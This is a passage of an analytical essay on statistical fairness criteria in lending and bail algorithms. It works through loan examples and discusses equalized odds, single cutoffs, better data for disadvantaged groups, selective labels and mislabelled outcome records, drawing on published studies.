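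The argument depends on what stays the same when we imagine someone in the other group. A repayer in L's middle band would gain nothing by being in H with the same record, because the strict lender refuses H's middle band too. But if all we know is that someone would repay, their chance of a loan is 15% in L and 64% in H, because H's repayers more often have records that show they are likely to repay. Long's student hands in the same paper in either section, so it makes sense to hold the paper fixed. It is less obvious that we should hold a credit record fixed, because the record may depend on the person's group.

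Long also tries to explain why equal chances for equally qualified people seem fair. Suppose the organizer of a caving trip knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but 30 of them have to stay behind. Each should have the same 20% chance of being left out. Long thinks we wrongly apply this intuition to cases where the decision-maker doesn't know who qualifies. The organizer can hold a fair lottery among qualified people, but a lender can only change the odds for people with a given score.

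Another of Long's examples is harder for supporters of equal error rates to answer. In it, a programme gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County have the higher base rate, so equal FPRs would require a higher cutoff for them. The programme would refuse some black defendants and pay white defendants with the same risk. Equal TPRs would also require a higher cutoff for black defendants, because a common cutoff gives the group with the higher base rate the higher TPR too. When selection is a benefit, equal error rates favour the group with the lower base rate, which isn't always the disadvantaged group.

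### Coins and rooms

Hedden's argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* uses an example in which group membership can't matter. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled.

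| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness. The algorithm satisfies calibration but violates the other ten, even though the base rates are equal, because room A has more people whose coin flips are easy to predict. No one could predict better from the labels, and the algorithm ignores which room people are in, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair and that none of those ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

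Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect which coins people get, whereas race and gender affect how people live and what their records contain. Violating a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness. In a reply summarized on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers agree that the criteria aren't necessary for every automated system. But they argue that Hedden's reasoning doesn't apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. A single counterexample can refute a universal rule without showing that equal error rates are irrelevant to lending.

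In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) objects to the debate itself. Narayanan argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so we have to study the organizations that use the algorithm. This objection applies to relying on calibration as much as to relying on equal error rates.

Hedden's conclusion also supports a single cutoff less than it seems to, because it concerns the fairness of predictions, which Hedden separates from the decisions based on them. A lender could keep a fair score and still use different cutoffs for different groups. Hedden mentions this as one possible way to deal with unjust effects.

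### What one cutoff can hide

The main objection to a single cutoff is that L's creditworthy members are much less likely to be approved, and the lender's choice of data can make this worse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how a decision-maker could exploit that choice. Suppose 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend, and a court jails everyone with a risk above 30%. A decision-maker who wants to spare white defendants uses past arrests to give black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but scores every white defendant at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, but the court jails only black defendants.

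When selection is a benefit, a decision maker can use the same trick by ignoring information about the disfavoured group, as the bank did when it scored people only by neighbourhood. An auditor who saw only scores and outcomes couldn't tell whether the bank had hidden information or never had it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore want auditors to inspect the algorithm and its data as well. They found no evidence that any organization had used this trick deliberately, but carelessness can have the same effect. Their own model predicted slightly better than COMPAS, which shows that a calibrated tool can leave useful information unused.

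A defender of one cutoff can reply that these scores are bad and that the principle applies to the best available score. But even an honest lender's best score depends on what the lender has chosen to record. In the example, the best score still leaves 400 of L's 600 repayers in the middle band with 400 defaulters.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the harm while keeping one cutoff. A court could jail fewer people from every group, or replace jail with supervision so that mistakes do less damage. Similarly, a lender could approve the middle band in both groups or start doubtful applicants on small loans. Approving the middle band would help most of L's repayers, but the lender with costly defaults would lose heavily. The researchers also suggest collecting more data, which could help the lender tell the 400 repayers from the 400 defaulters.

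## The case for better information about the lower-rate group

Requiring equal error rates and using a single cutoff both take the lender's information as given. On a third view, L's creditworthy applicants do badly because the lender can't recognize them, so it should find out more about them. Reich calls this affirmative information, as an alternative to affirmative action. Under Reich's theorem, a lender can match L's TPR to H's without over-representing L if its decisions about L are more reliable.

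Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that when unfairness comes from small samples or unmeasured variables, the remedy is to collect data rather than constrain the model. Hardt and colleagues' method can randomize predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unethical in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. Improving fairness by collecting data means spending money on the data instead of giving up accuracy.

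### What the new data would have to do

Suppose the lender obtains new records on the 800 people in L's middle band. The records move 325 of them up to a 90% chance of repaying and 325 down to 10%, and say nothing useful about the other 150. The lender still approves only the 90% band. (The halves in the table are expected numbers.)

| | L before | L after | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 425 | 850 |
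| Repayers approved | 90 | 382.5 | 765 |
| TPR | 15% | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| FPR | 0.7% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| PPV | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| NPV | 73.2% | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| Mean squared error of the score | 0.154 | 0.102 | 0.154 |

L now gets 425 of the 1,275 loans, or a third, which is also its share of the repayers. Nobody in H loses a loan. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the lender's profit rises from 285 to 382.5, where 1 is the profit on one repaid loan.

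Equalized odds still fails, because a defaulter in H is 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in L. Reich thinks this may not matter in lending. But when being selected is a burden, the harmless members of H are the ones with a complaint, and better data about L do not help them.

To equalize the true positive rates with one cutoff, the lender has to cut its squared error for group L by a third while its squared error for group H stays the same.

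A profit-seeking lender might also collect the same records for H, where they would sort the middle band equally well and earn the lender the same extra 97.5. H's TPR would then rise to 88%, and half of the original gap would return. Reich opposes making H's predictions worse on purpose. Reich suggests that lenders use whatever data they already have on everyone and then search further for qualified people in L, but a lender would need some reason other than profit to search harder in one group.

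### Reich's experiment

Reich tried the idea on the US household survey described earlier, in which H is the more educated group (55% of the sample) and the base rates are about 93% in H and 89% in L. A score predicted whether people would pay their housing costs in 2016 from answers they had given two years before. Reich compared three policies:

- **Blind prediction** uses only assets, debts and monthly income, with one cutoff.
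- **Affirmative action** uses the same scores but lowers L's cutoff until its TPR matches H's.
- **Affirmative information** keeps one cutoff and H's original scores, but gives L new scores from a much larger set of answers. These cover household finances in detail, as well as food security, family structure and use of social programmes.

The richer data reduced the mean squared error for L slightly, from 0.098 to 0.092. Giving everyone in L the same 89% score would also produce an error of about 0.098, so the three original variables were of very little use in predicting who in L would pay. Most of the uncertainty remained after Reich added the other variables.

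With the cutoffs held fixed, affirmative action made the TPRs about equal, as intended. Affirmative information raised L's TPR at many cutoffs, but by less. At every cutoff, a larger share of loans was repaid under affirmative information than under affirmative action.

But lenders wouldn't hold their cutoffs fixed, so Reich let the lender choose them again to maximize the number of good loans minus *k* times the number of bad ones. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter overall. H's TPR fell and L's rose modestly until the two were equal. Once a bad loan cost about 45 times what a good one earned, no pair of cutoffs with equal TPRs was profitable, so lending stopped. Under affirmative information, H's TPR hardly changed, and L's was higher than under affirmative action for all but the lowest values of *k*.

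This is good evidence that a modest gain in accuracy can help L more than a rule the lender can partly undo. It is weaker evidence that better information can produce equality, because the policy does not ensure that L's true positive rate reaches H's. The lender in the experiment also pays nothing for its data.

### Why the remedy weakens when cutoffs are low

Better data spreads out the lower-rate group's scores. If the cutoff is high, most of the group starts below it and the spread moves some people above it, but if the cutoff is low, most start above it and some are moved below. Reich found that affirmative information did worst where the cutoff was well below the average score.

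The loan example shows how this can hurt L's repayers. Suppose the lender approves the top two bands. Before it has the new records, it approves 490 of L's 600 repayers, or 81.7%. Afterwards it refuses the 325 people who have moved down to 10%, of whom 32.5 would have repaid, so L's TPR falls to 76.25%. H's stays at 97.1%, so the gap grows from 15 to 21 points. L's share of the loans drops from 35.3% to 25.8%.

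The lender benefits from this because it avoids 292.5 defaults. Some of the people it refuses may also be better off, if a default would have harmed them. But anyone who wants better data to equalize the true positive rates should first check how strict the lender is.

### Are credit scores less accurate for disadvantaged groups?

In the loan example, the lender starts out knowing as much about L as about H, but real lenders often know less about L. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the anonymized credit reports of 50 million Americans to property, lender and demographic records, and studied mortgage applications between 2009 and 2016.

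Nobody observes whether a refused mortgage applicant would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. They measured how often VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked a random non-defaulter above a random defaulter. It did so 86.3% of the time for non-minority applicants and 80.5% for minority applicants. The figure was 78.7% for the poorest quarter of applicants and 86.8% for everyone else.

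One possible cause is that the formula fits the majority better, since most borrowers in the data belong to the majority and US lenders can't use race in a score. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from 219 credit-report variables. The most accurate model had a gap of 4.7 percentage points between minority and non-minority applicants. The gap was 4.8 points when they trained a separate model for each group and 4.6 points when they gave both groups equal weight.

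The main problem was in the credit reports. Among people with only one or two accounts on file, the credit score correctly ranked a person who defaulted against one who didn't 72% of the time, compared with 85% among people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Differences in credit files explained about half of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants, and about half of the gap between lower- and higher-income applicants.

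Blattner and Nelson then estimated what better scores would do, for which they needed to know how often borrowers who barely qualified would default. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. They used the extra loans to measure this. Among borrowers who barely qualified, about 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of the others fell behind, so lenders seem to have held both groups to roughly the same standard. However, the random error in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants.

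The table gives their estimates for refinancing loans. An applicant is "wrongly refused" if their true risk was low enough to qualify, whatever later happened to them.

| | Minority: approved | Minority: wrongly refused | Low-income: approved | Low-income: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing information | 37.4% | 9.7% | 35.7% | 6.2% |
| Credit scores as precise as for the other group | 45.4% | 6.0% | 36.5% | 8.6% |
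| Lender sees only the credit score | 37.4% | 14.0% | 33.7% | 12.6% |

Lenders approved 54.5% of non-minority applicants. More precise scores would close about half of the gap in approvals between them and minority applicants. The rest would remain because the groups' risks differ.

With more precise scores, approvals of low-income applicants would barely rise, and the rate of wrongful refusals would go up. Lenders in the model move their cutoffs when scores improve, which also changes who counts as qualified, so the wrongful-refusal rates before and after aren't strictly comparable. The low-income estimates are also less reliable because the examinations had only a weak effect on lending to this group. Still, these results don't support a general claim that more precise scores will get more people approved.

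### More borrowers or more about each borrower

"Collect more data" can mean two things. The lender can add more past borrowers to its records, or it can learn something new about each applicant. Chen and colleagues worked out when each one helps by splitting a group's error rate into three parts:

- **Bias** is error from a model too rigid to fit the group. A more flexible model can reduce it.
- **Variance** is error that changes with the sample the model happened to learn from. More examples reduce it.
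- **Noise** is what remains when the model makes the best possible use of its variables. Only new variables reduce it.

"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" proves that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors unless it gets new information or makes avoidable errors. Thin credit files are a source of such noise, and adding a million more borrowers to the training data wouldn't reduce it, because it wouldn't add an account to anyone's file.

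Chen and colleagues tried this diagnosis on 32,561 US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Women were the lower-rate group. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. When the researchers increased the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap in missed high earners shrank by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data of the same kind, the groups would still differ by about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false positive rates.

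The remaining gap was wider among executives and managers than in other occupations. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other occupations. "Manager" may therefore be too broad a category to predict a woman's pay well, and a lender or employer could try recording more specific job titles.

In one of the other two cases, a model predicted book ratings from reviews, and the gap between male and female authors looked as if it would disappear with more examples from the less represented gender. The other model predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different error rates, and among cancer patients, the share of wrong predictions ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Base rates alone can't explain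 differences like that, and the remedy might be either data from more patients or better measurements.

### Bank-account data in lending

Bank accounts are a promising source of new variables, because people who have never borrowed still have income and bills. Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested bank account data in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the nonprofit FinRegLab, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They built models to predict default on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, with and without data on the money going in and out of people's bank accounts.

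The gains were small. These are the shares of pairs that their machine-learning models ranked correctly.

| | Credit reports only | With bank-account data |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic consumers | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| White consumers | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Low-to-moderate incomes | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Higher incomes | 88.4% | 88.6% |

Both gaps narrowed by less than half a percentage point. With logistic regression, an older and simpler method, the bank data helped white consumers slightly more than black and Hispanic ones. Switching from logistic regression to machine learning narrowed the racial gap more than the bank data did, from 2.5 points to 1.4 with credit reports alone. Blattner and Nelson had found that better methods hardly narrowed the gap. This may be partly because their sample included people whom lenders had refused, whereas everyone in Zhao and Cochran's sample had opened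 an account.

Zhao and Cochran also simulated approvals for lenders with different limits on predicted default, and found the pattern that Reich describes. When they used machine learning to add bank data to a traditional credit score, approvals rose from 65.2% to 65.6% for lenders with a 3% limit, but fell from 81.5% to 79.4% for lenders with a 7% limit. The share of defaulters approved by lenders with the 7% limit also fell, from 31.6% to 27.1%.

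These figures probably understate how much bank data can help people with thin files. Only about 2,000 people in the sample had no traditional credit score, and about 3,000 more had a score but at most two accounts on file. Zhao and Cochran believe the results would have been stronger with more such people, but say they can't establish this.

Evidence from small-business lending is more encouraging. Hair, Howell and colleagues (2025) studied three financial technology companies and found that business bank statements improved default predictions most for younger owners, whose personal credit scores put them at a disadvantage. Lenders that relied heavily on these statements also approved more younger owners relative to older ones.

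In both studies, the lender gets the new data on everyone. This is less than Reich proposes, and it narrows a gap only if the data happen to be more informative about the disadvantaged group.

### Why deleting sensitive data can widen the gaps

Many organizations instead remove variables that seem sensitive. As Reich warns, this makes the score less precise and can pull the scores of good applicants in L even closer to a low average.

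The last row of Blattner and Nelson's estimates covers the case where mortgage lenders see only an applicant's credit score, and not income, home equity or anything else. Lenders would approve the same share of minority applicants as before but choose them less well. Wrongful refusals would rise from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants, but only from 3.2% to 3.9% for others.

Deletion can also make group membership useful to a lender that previously had no use for it. Suppose a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender approves only applicants with at least a 60% chance of repaying. It then deletes the data that separated the top two bands. In the merged band, 71% of H's applicants would repay and 54% of L's. If the lender knows each applicant's group, it will approve H's applicants in this band and reject L's. Otherwise, it has to make the same decision for both groups.

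| | H's TPR | L's TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 64% | 15% |
| After, if the lender can't tell the groups apart | 97% | 82% |
| After, if it can | 97% | 0% |

A lender that can't tell the groups apart gives everyone in the merged band a score of 65% and approves them all, so here the deletion helps L. But a lender that knows or can guess each applicant's group refuses all of L. With full data, knowing the group would not have helped the lender.

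Deletion can narrow a gap by hurting everyone. It did so in the survey experiment by Reich and Vijaykumar, where reliable payers in H lost more than those in L.

### Cost, privacy and what no data can settle

The most obvious objection is that data cost money. In the loan example, sorting L's middle band earns the strict lender 97.5 times the profit on one repaid loan, or about 12% of that profit for each of the 800 people it investigates. The lender would lose money if the check cost more than that per person. Much of the expense is also fixed. Zhao and Cochran note that small lenders may find new data and models daunting to adopt. If L had 200 members instead of 2,000, the gain would be a tenth as large, but the lender would need the same systems. The groups that lenders know least about may therefore be the least profitable for them to study, unless someone else pays for the data.

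Privacy is a harder problem because the burden is unequal by design. In Reich's experiment, members of H are judged on three financial figures, while less educated people also have to reveal whether they have enough to eat and whether they use social programmes. A creditworthy person in L gets a better chance of a loan, but at a price that an equally creditworthy person in H doesn't pay. (The law also limits which of these facts a lender may use.)

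Letting people choose whether to disclose doesn't fully solve this. Suppose everyone in L's middle band knows what their records would show, and only the 325 people with good records share them. About 108 of the 475 who keep theirs private would repay, or 23%. A lender that understood this would lower their score from 50% to 23%, including for people who merely value their privacy. A strict lender would have rejected them anyway, but a lenient one might now reject them for not sharing their records.

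No amount of disclosure would remove all the uncertainty. In Blattner and Nelson's data, the part of the accuracy gap that file types didn't explain was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which traditional credit reports often miss, didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income workers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to foresee. Even a lender with complete records of past earnings couldn't predict every job loss.

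A lender could have a person decide such cases instead of the algorithm. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, tested models that abstain when their predictions are too uncertain. Abstaining reduced errors but not the imbalance in outcomes between groups. In the loan example, 150 people in L and 800 in H would still have a 50% score after the lender had bought its new data. The lender would have to decide what to do with them, and would again face the choice between equal error rates and a single cutoff.

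## Whether recorded outcomes and base rates can be trusted

In the loan example, 60% of H and 30% of L would repay, and the lender's error rates follow from those figures. A real lender has to estimate base rates and error rates from its records, which may be incomplete or wrong. If the records understate how many people in L would repay, equalizing the recorded error rates won't equalize the true ones. The scores used with a single cutoff come from the same records, as would any better predictions about L.

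Bargh and colleagues point out that checking equalized odds, unlike checking statistical parity, requires reliable outcome records. The lender would need these records for every applicant, including those it refused.

### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

Suppose the strict lender knows only the outcomes of its own loans. In L it approved 100 people, of whom 90 repaid, and refused 1,900. L's base rate could be anywhere from 4.5%, if none of those refused would have repaid, to 99.5%, if all of them would have. The lender's TPR in L would be 100% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. H's base rate could be anywhere from 38% to 96%, so the lender can't tell which group has the higher one. Each base-rate range is as wide as the share of the group that the lender refused. Under the lenient cutoff, the ranges narrow to 24.5–79.5% in L and 58–76% in H, but they still overlap.

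*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to test a new rule only on people the lender accepted in the past. The strict lender's past borrowers all come from the top band, but 85% of L's repayers are in the other two. The paper instead uses a model to fill in the missing outcomes and examines how the model's errors distort the measured gap. If the lender assumed that 30% of L's middle band would repay, when 50% actually would, it would count 440 repayers in L instead of 600. L's TPR would then appear to be 20.5% instead of 15%. So a lender that is too pessimistic about the people it refuses also underestimates how many good borrowers it turns away.

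*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much of the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness can be learned from incomplete outcome data.

### Using differences between bail judges

Courts have the same problem, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) addresses this problem using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Selection here means release before trial, which benefits the defendant. Outcome 1 means that the defendant, if released, would attend court and not be rearrested. Missing court or being rearrested counts as misconduct.

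Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among those released, 26.6% of white defendants and 33.2% of Black defendants committed misconduct. From these figures alone, the misconduct rate if all defendants were released could be anywhere from 20.4% to 43.7% for white defendants and from 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants.

To narrow the ranges, Arnold and colleagues compared 268 judges. The city assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so judges in the same court at about the same time see similar defendants, but some release many more than others. The method has three steps:

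1. For each judge and race, estimate the release rate and the misconduct rate among those released, adjusting for court and time.
2. Plot one against the other. Misconduct rates tend to be higher for more lenient judges, who release riskier people.
3. Extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate of the whole group.

The most flexible version of the trend gives misconduct rates of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. The base rates are therefore 65.4% and 56.4%, which makes white defendants the higher-rate group. With a base rate, a selection rate and a PPV for each group, we can calculate the error rates:

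TPR = selection rate × PPV / base rate

FPR = selection rate × (1 − PPV) / (1 − base rate)

Citywide, the average TPR is about 86% for white defendants and 82% for Black defendants, and the average FPRs are about 59% and 53%. Both rates are higher for white defendants, the group with the higher base rate, as they would be under a single cutoff. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues found a gap of 6.8 percentage points in release rates. They attribute 4.2 points of it, or 62%, to judges treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same potential for misconduct.

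Arnold and colleagues call this part disparate impact. It includes racial bias and the effects of accurate predictions from imperfect information, and they found evidence of both using a further model of how judges decide. A supporter of a single cutoff would object only to the bias.

The estimates depend on how the researchers extend the trend. Black defendants account for 49.7% of the releases, so whether they are over-represented depends on their share of the cases in which release would lead to no misconduct.

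| Shape of the trend | White base rate | Black base rate | Black share of cases with outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 66.2% | 60.0% | 49.7% |
| Quadratic curve | 68.1% | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| Flexible local fit | 65.4% | 56.4% | 48.5% |

Over-representation is 1.2 points with the flexible fit and disappears with the straight-line fit. The finding of disparate impact is more robust. If the misconduct rate of white defendants is 34.6%, the disparate impact would disappear only if the rate for Black defendants reached 51.6%, which is far above any of the three estimates.

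### From judges to algorithms

An algorithm is harder to audit than a judge because it may recommend releasing people whom the judge jailed. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, therefore extended a second trend across judges to estimate the share of each group that would be released by the algorithm and then commit misconduct. They tested a machine-learning model that did not use race and set it to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did.

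The estimates imply false positive rates (FPRs) of about 65% for white defendants and 49% for Black defendants, and true positive rates (TPRs) of about 85% and 83%, respectively. On average, the algorithm's release rate was 7.9 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The FPR gap was statistically distinguishable from zero but the TPR gap was not, so an auditor who checked only for equal opportunity, which requires equal TPRs, might have found nothing wrong.

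Measuring the 7.9-point gap only among people the judges had released would have understated it by 1.2 points. That is a small error, but New York judges release most defendants. The error could be much larger for a lender that refuses 95% of a group.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the same approach to build new risk scores. In the 2024 draft, a conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The researchers estimated how much each input, such as a past felony conviction, differed between such defendants, subtracted that difference, and refitted the model. This removed the gap in scores and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%,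 so removing the gap made the scores only slightly less accurate.

### What a lender would need

To use this method, a lender would need several loan officers who receive applications more or less at random and approve different shares of them. It would also need repayment records for the people they approve, which lenders already have. Some officers would have to approve most of their applicants, because extending a trend from 5% approval to 100% would be little better than guessing. No New York judge released everyone, but Arnold and colleagues note that some released 85% or more on average. The officers also must not affect repayment except through their approval decisions, and they probably would if they set interest rates too.

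A lender that decides by algorithm has no officers to compare, but it could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If the strict lender did this for 190 of the 1,900 people it refuses in L, about 51 would repay and 139 would default. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the experiment would lose about as much as 783 repaid loans earn, while the lender's whole profit in the example equals the earnings from 285. Even then, the lender could only estimate that L's TPR is between about 13% and 19%. Very small loans would reduce the loss, but people who repay a small loan might not repay a large one.

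Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, describe a way to get more precise estimates from such a sample. Within each group, they use the people with known outcomes to model how the outcome depends on the score and other data. They then predict everyone else's outcomes and calculate the error rates from those predictions. In two medical audits, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the sample would. However, the method assumes that the people with known outcomes are a random sample. A lender's ordinary borrowers aren't, so the lender would still have to run the experiment.

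### Records that are wrong more often in one group

Complete records can also contain errors. In Kenya, for example, someone who buys a resold SIM card can inherit the previous owner's debt record. If such errors are more common in L, its recorded base rate will be too low.

Suppose the lender has a recorded outcome for everyone and H's records are correct. In L, 750 people would repay, but the records list a random fifth of them, 150 people, as defaulters. The lender therefore sees the same 600 repayers and 1,400 defaulters as before. Its classifier has a recorded TPR of 74% and FPR of 26% in both groups.

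| Group L | According to the records | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 444 of 600 | 555 of 750 |
| Defaulters approved | 364 of 1,400 | 253 of 1,250 |
| TPR | 74% | 74% |
| FPR | 26% | 20.2% |
| PPV | 55% | 68.7% |
| L's share of all repayers | 33.3% | 38.5% |

Because the errors are random, the classifier also approves 74% of the 150 repayers in L who were mislabelled as defaulters, or 111 people. The records count their loans as bad. Excluding these people, the lender has approved 253 of the 1,250 real defaulters in L, or 20.2%, compared with 26% in H. The lender is therefore stricter with L than the records indicate, and would have to approve 72 more defaulters in L to equalize the actual false positive rates. L is also less over-represented than it seems, because it gets 42.4% of the loans and has 38.5% of the repayers, not the recorded 33.3%.

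If the errors aren't random, they can hide harm to repayers instead. Whatever caused the wrong record, such as someone else's debt, may also lower the person's score. Suppose the classifier approved only 26% of the mislabelled people, the same rate as for other recorded defaulters. L's true FPR would then be 26%, the same as H's, but its true TPR would be 64.4%.

An auditor can sometimes rule out large random errors. If the records mislabelled a fifth of L's repayers as defaulters at every score, no score band could have a recorded repayment rate above 80%. L's top band in the original example has a rate of 90%, so random errors there could affect at most a tenth of repayers. This check wouldn't detect errors concentrated among people with low scores.

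Mislabelled records also distort decisions made with a single cutoff. If a fifth of repayers in L are recorded as defaulters, people in L with a 60% chance of repaying will have a recorded repayment rate of 48%. A score calibrated to those records would put them below a cutoff of 50%, while people in H with the same true chance would be above it. More data about L can reduce noise in credit scores, but it would not correct this error because the score would still be predicting the wrong records.

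Records can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Gao and Gronsbell cite a commercial health system that used patients' costs to represent how much care they needed. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because of unequal access to care, so the system overlooked many Black patients who needed extra help.

### What each criterion assumes

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that fairness criteria depend on beliefs about how records relate to real merit. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the construct space), the measurements available (the observed space) and the decisions. A college might care about ability, for example, but see only grades and test scores. Since nobody can observe the construct space, the college has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues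 describe two assumptions:

- **"What you see is what you get"** means that differences in the measurements closely match real differences between people.
- **"We're all equal"** means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, whatever the measurements show.

Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, records accurately reflect ability, so a college is fair if it treats applicants with similar records similarly. Forcing equal results for each group would be unfair because some applicants would lose places to less able ones. But if the groups are equally able and the measurements are biased against one of them, treating similar records alike carries the bias into the decisions, and requiring equal results for each group prevents discrimination.

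Equalized odds combines parts of both views, because its supporters needn't trust the data that go into the score but must trust the outcome records. Suppose L's true base rate were 60%, the same as H's, and were recorded as 30% only because of errors. L would then have half of the repayers, but a lender that equalized the recorded true and false positive rates at 74% and 26% would give L only 42.4% of the loans. Equal selection rates would be closer to what equalized odds is meant to achieve, because groups with the same true base rate and the same true error rates also have the same selection rate.

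*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a similar example from criminal justice. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high even if the true rates are equal. The COMPAS data, which record new arrests, could have this problem. So could the bail studies, although Arnold and colleagues got similar results in the 2024 draft when they counted only missed court dates, which don't depend on police making an arrest.

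### False gaps and real gaps with unjust causes

A gap in base rates can be real and still be unjust. Suppose employers discriminate against people in L, who therefore earn less and default more often. Only 30% of L would then repay, and the records are correct, so there is no error in them to fix. A lender that equalized error rates would still have to over-represent L.

Friedler and colleagues allow for this with another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the causes of the difference are outside people's control. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a refinement in which groups can have equal potential but differ in the talents they have been able to develop. A college might reasonably select for potential, since it can develop students' talents. A lender is less able to do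 so, because it loses money on a default whatever the cause, and the default may harm the borrower too.

Friedler and colleagues relate the choice to the economist John Roemer's view of equal opportunity, which holds people responsible for their own efforts but not for the circumstances of their birth. Roemer suggests that people disagree partly about when in life society should equalize opportunity. Those who think it should still do so when people apply for loans may welcome L's over-representation as a partial remedy, while those who think schools and employers should have done it earlier may see the over-representation as making the lender pay for those institutions' failures.

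In their bail research, Arnold and colleagues caution that racial differences in misconduct may result from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, or from discrimination in housing and jobs. Their method takes those differences as given and measures only the disparity that judges add.

A recorded gap can also be partly real and partly due to errors. In the example with 150 mislabelled repayers, L's true base rate is 37.5%, so errors account for 7.5 points of the recorded 30-point gap. The other 22.5 points are real and, however they arose, are enough to make over-representation unavoidable under equalized odds.

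## What approving more of the lower-rate group does to borrowers and lenders

Suppose the lender's records are correct, so the three bands describe the applicants accurately. Equalizing error rates gives L many more loans than one strict cutoff would, and many of the extra borrowers default. Whether L benefits depends on how a loan affects those who repay it and those who don't.

A lender that earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 1.5 on each default breaks even on an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying. With a single cutoff for both groups, it approves only applicants in the 90% band. Under equalized odds, it earns the most at the point used earlier, where the true positive rate is 74% and the false positive rate is 26%.

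| | One cutoff | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid loans in L | 90 | 444 |
| Defaults in L | 10 | 364 |
| Repaid loans in H | 765 | 888 |
| Defaults in H | 85 | 208 |
| Profit from L | 75 | −102 |
| Profit from H | 637.5 | 576 |
| Total profit | 712.5 | 474 |

The extra loans all go to the 50% band, where each loses 0.25 on average, and the lender's profit falls by a third. In group L, 354 more people repay a loan and 354 more default on one. The lender could recover the lost profit from repayers in both groups by earning about 18% more on each repaid loan, if the higher charges didn't change who applied or who repaid.

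The effect is different for a lender that loses only 0.8 on a default. It breaks even at a 44% chance of repaying, so with one cutoff it approves the top two bands in both groups and makes a profit of 939. To equalize the error rates, it rejects 646 people it would have approved: 554 in H, half of whom would repay, and 92 in L. It avoids 323 defaults, but its profit falls to 874.4 and nobody gains a loan. L's share of the loans rises from 35.3% to 42.4% even though L gets fewer of them. The lender in Reich's experiment also cut H's true positive rate when it had to equalize the two.

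### When extra loans lower a group's credit scores

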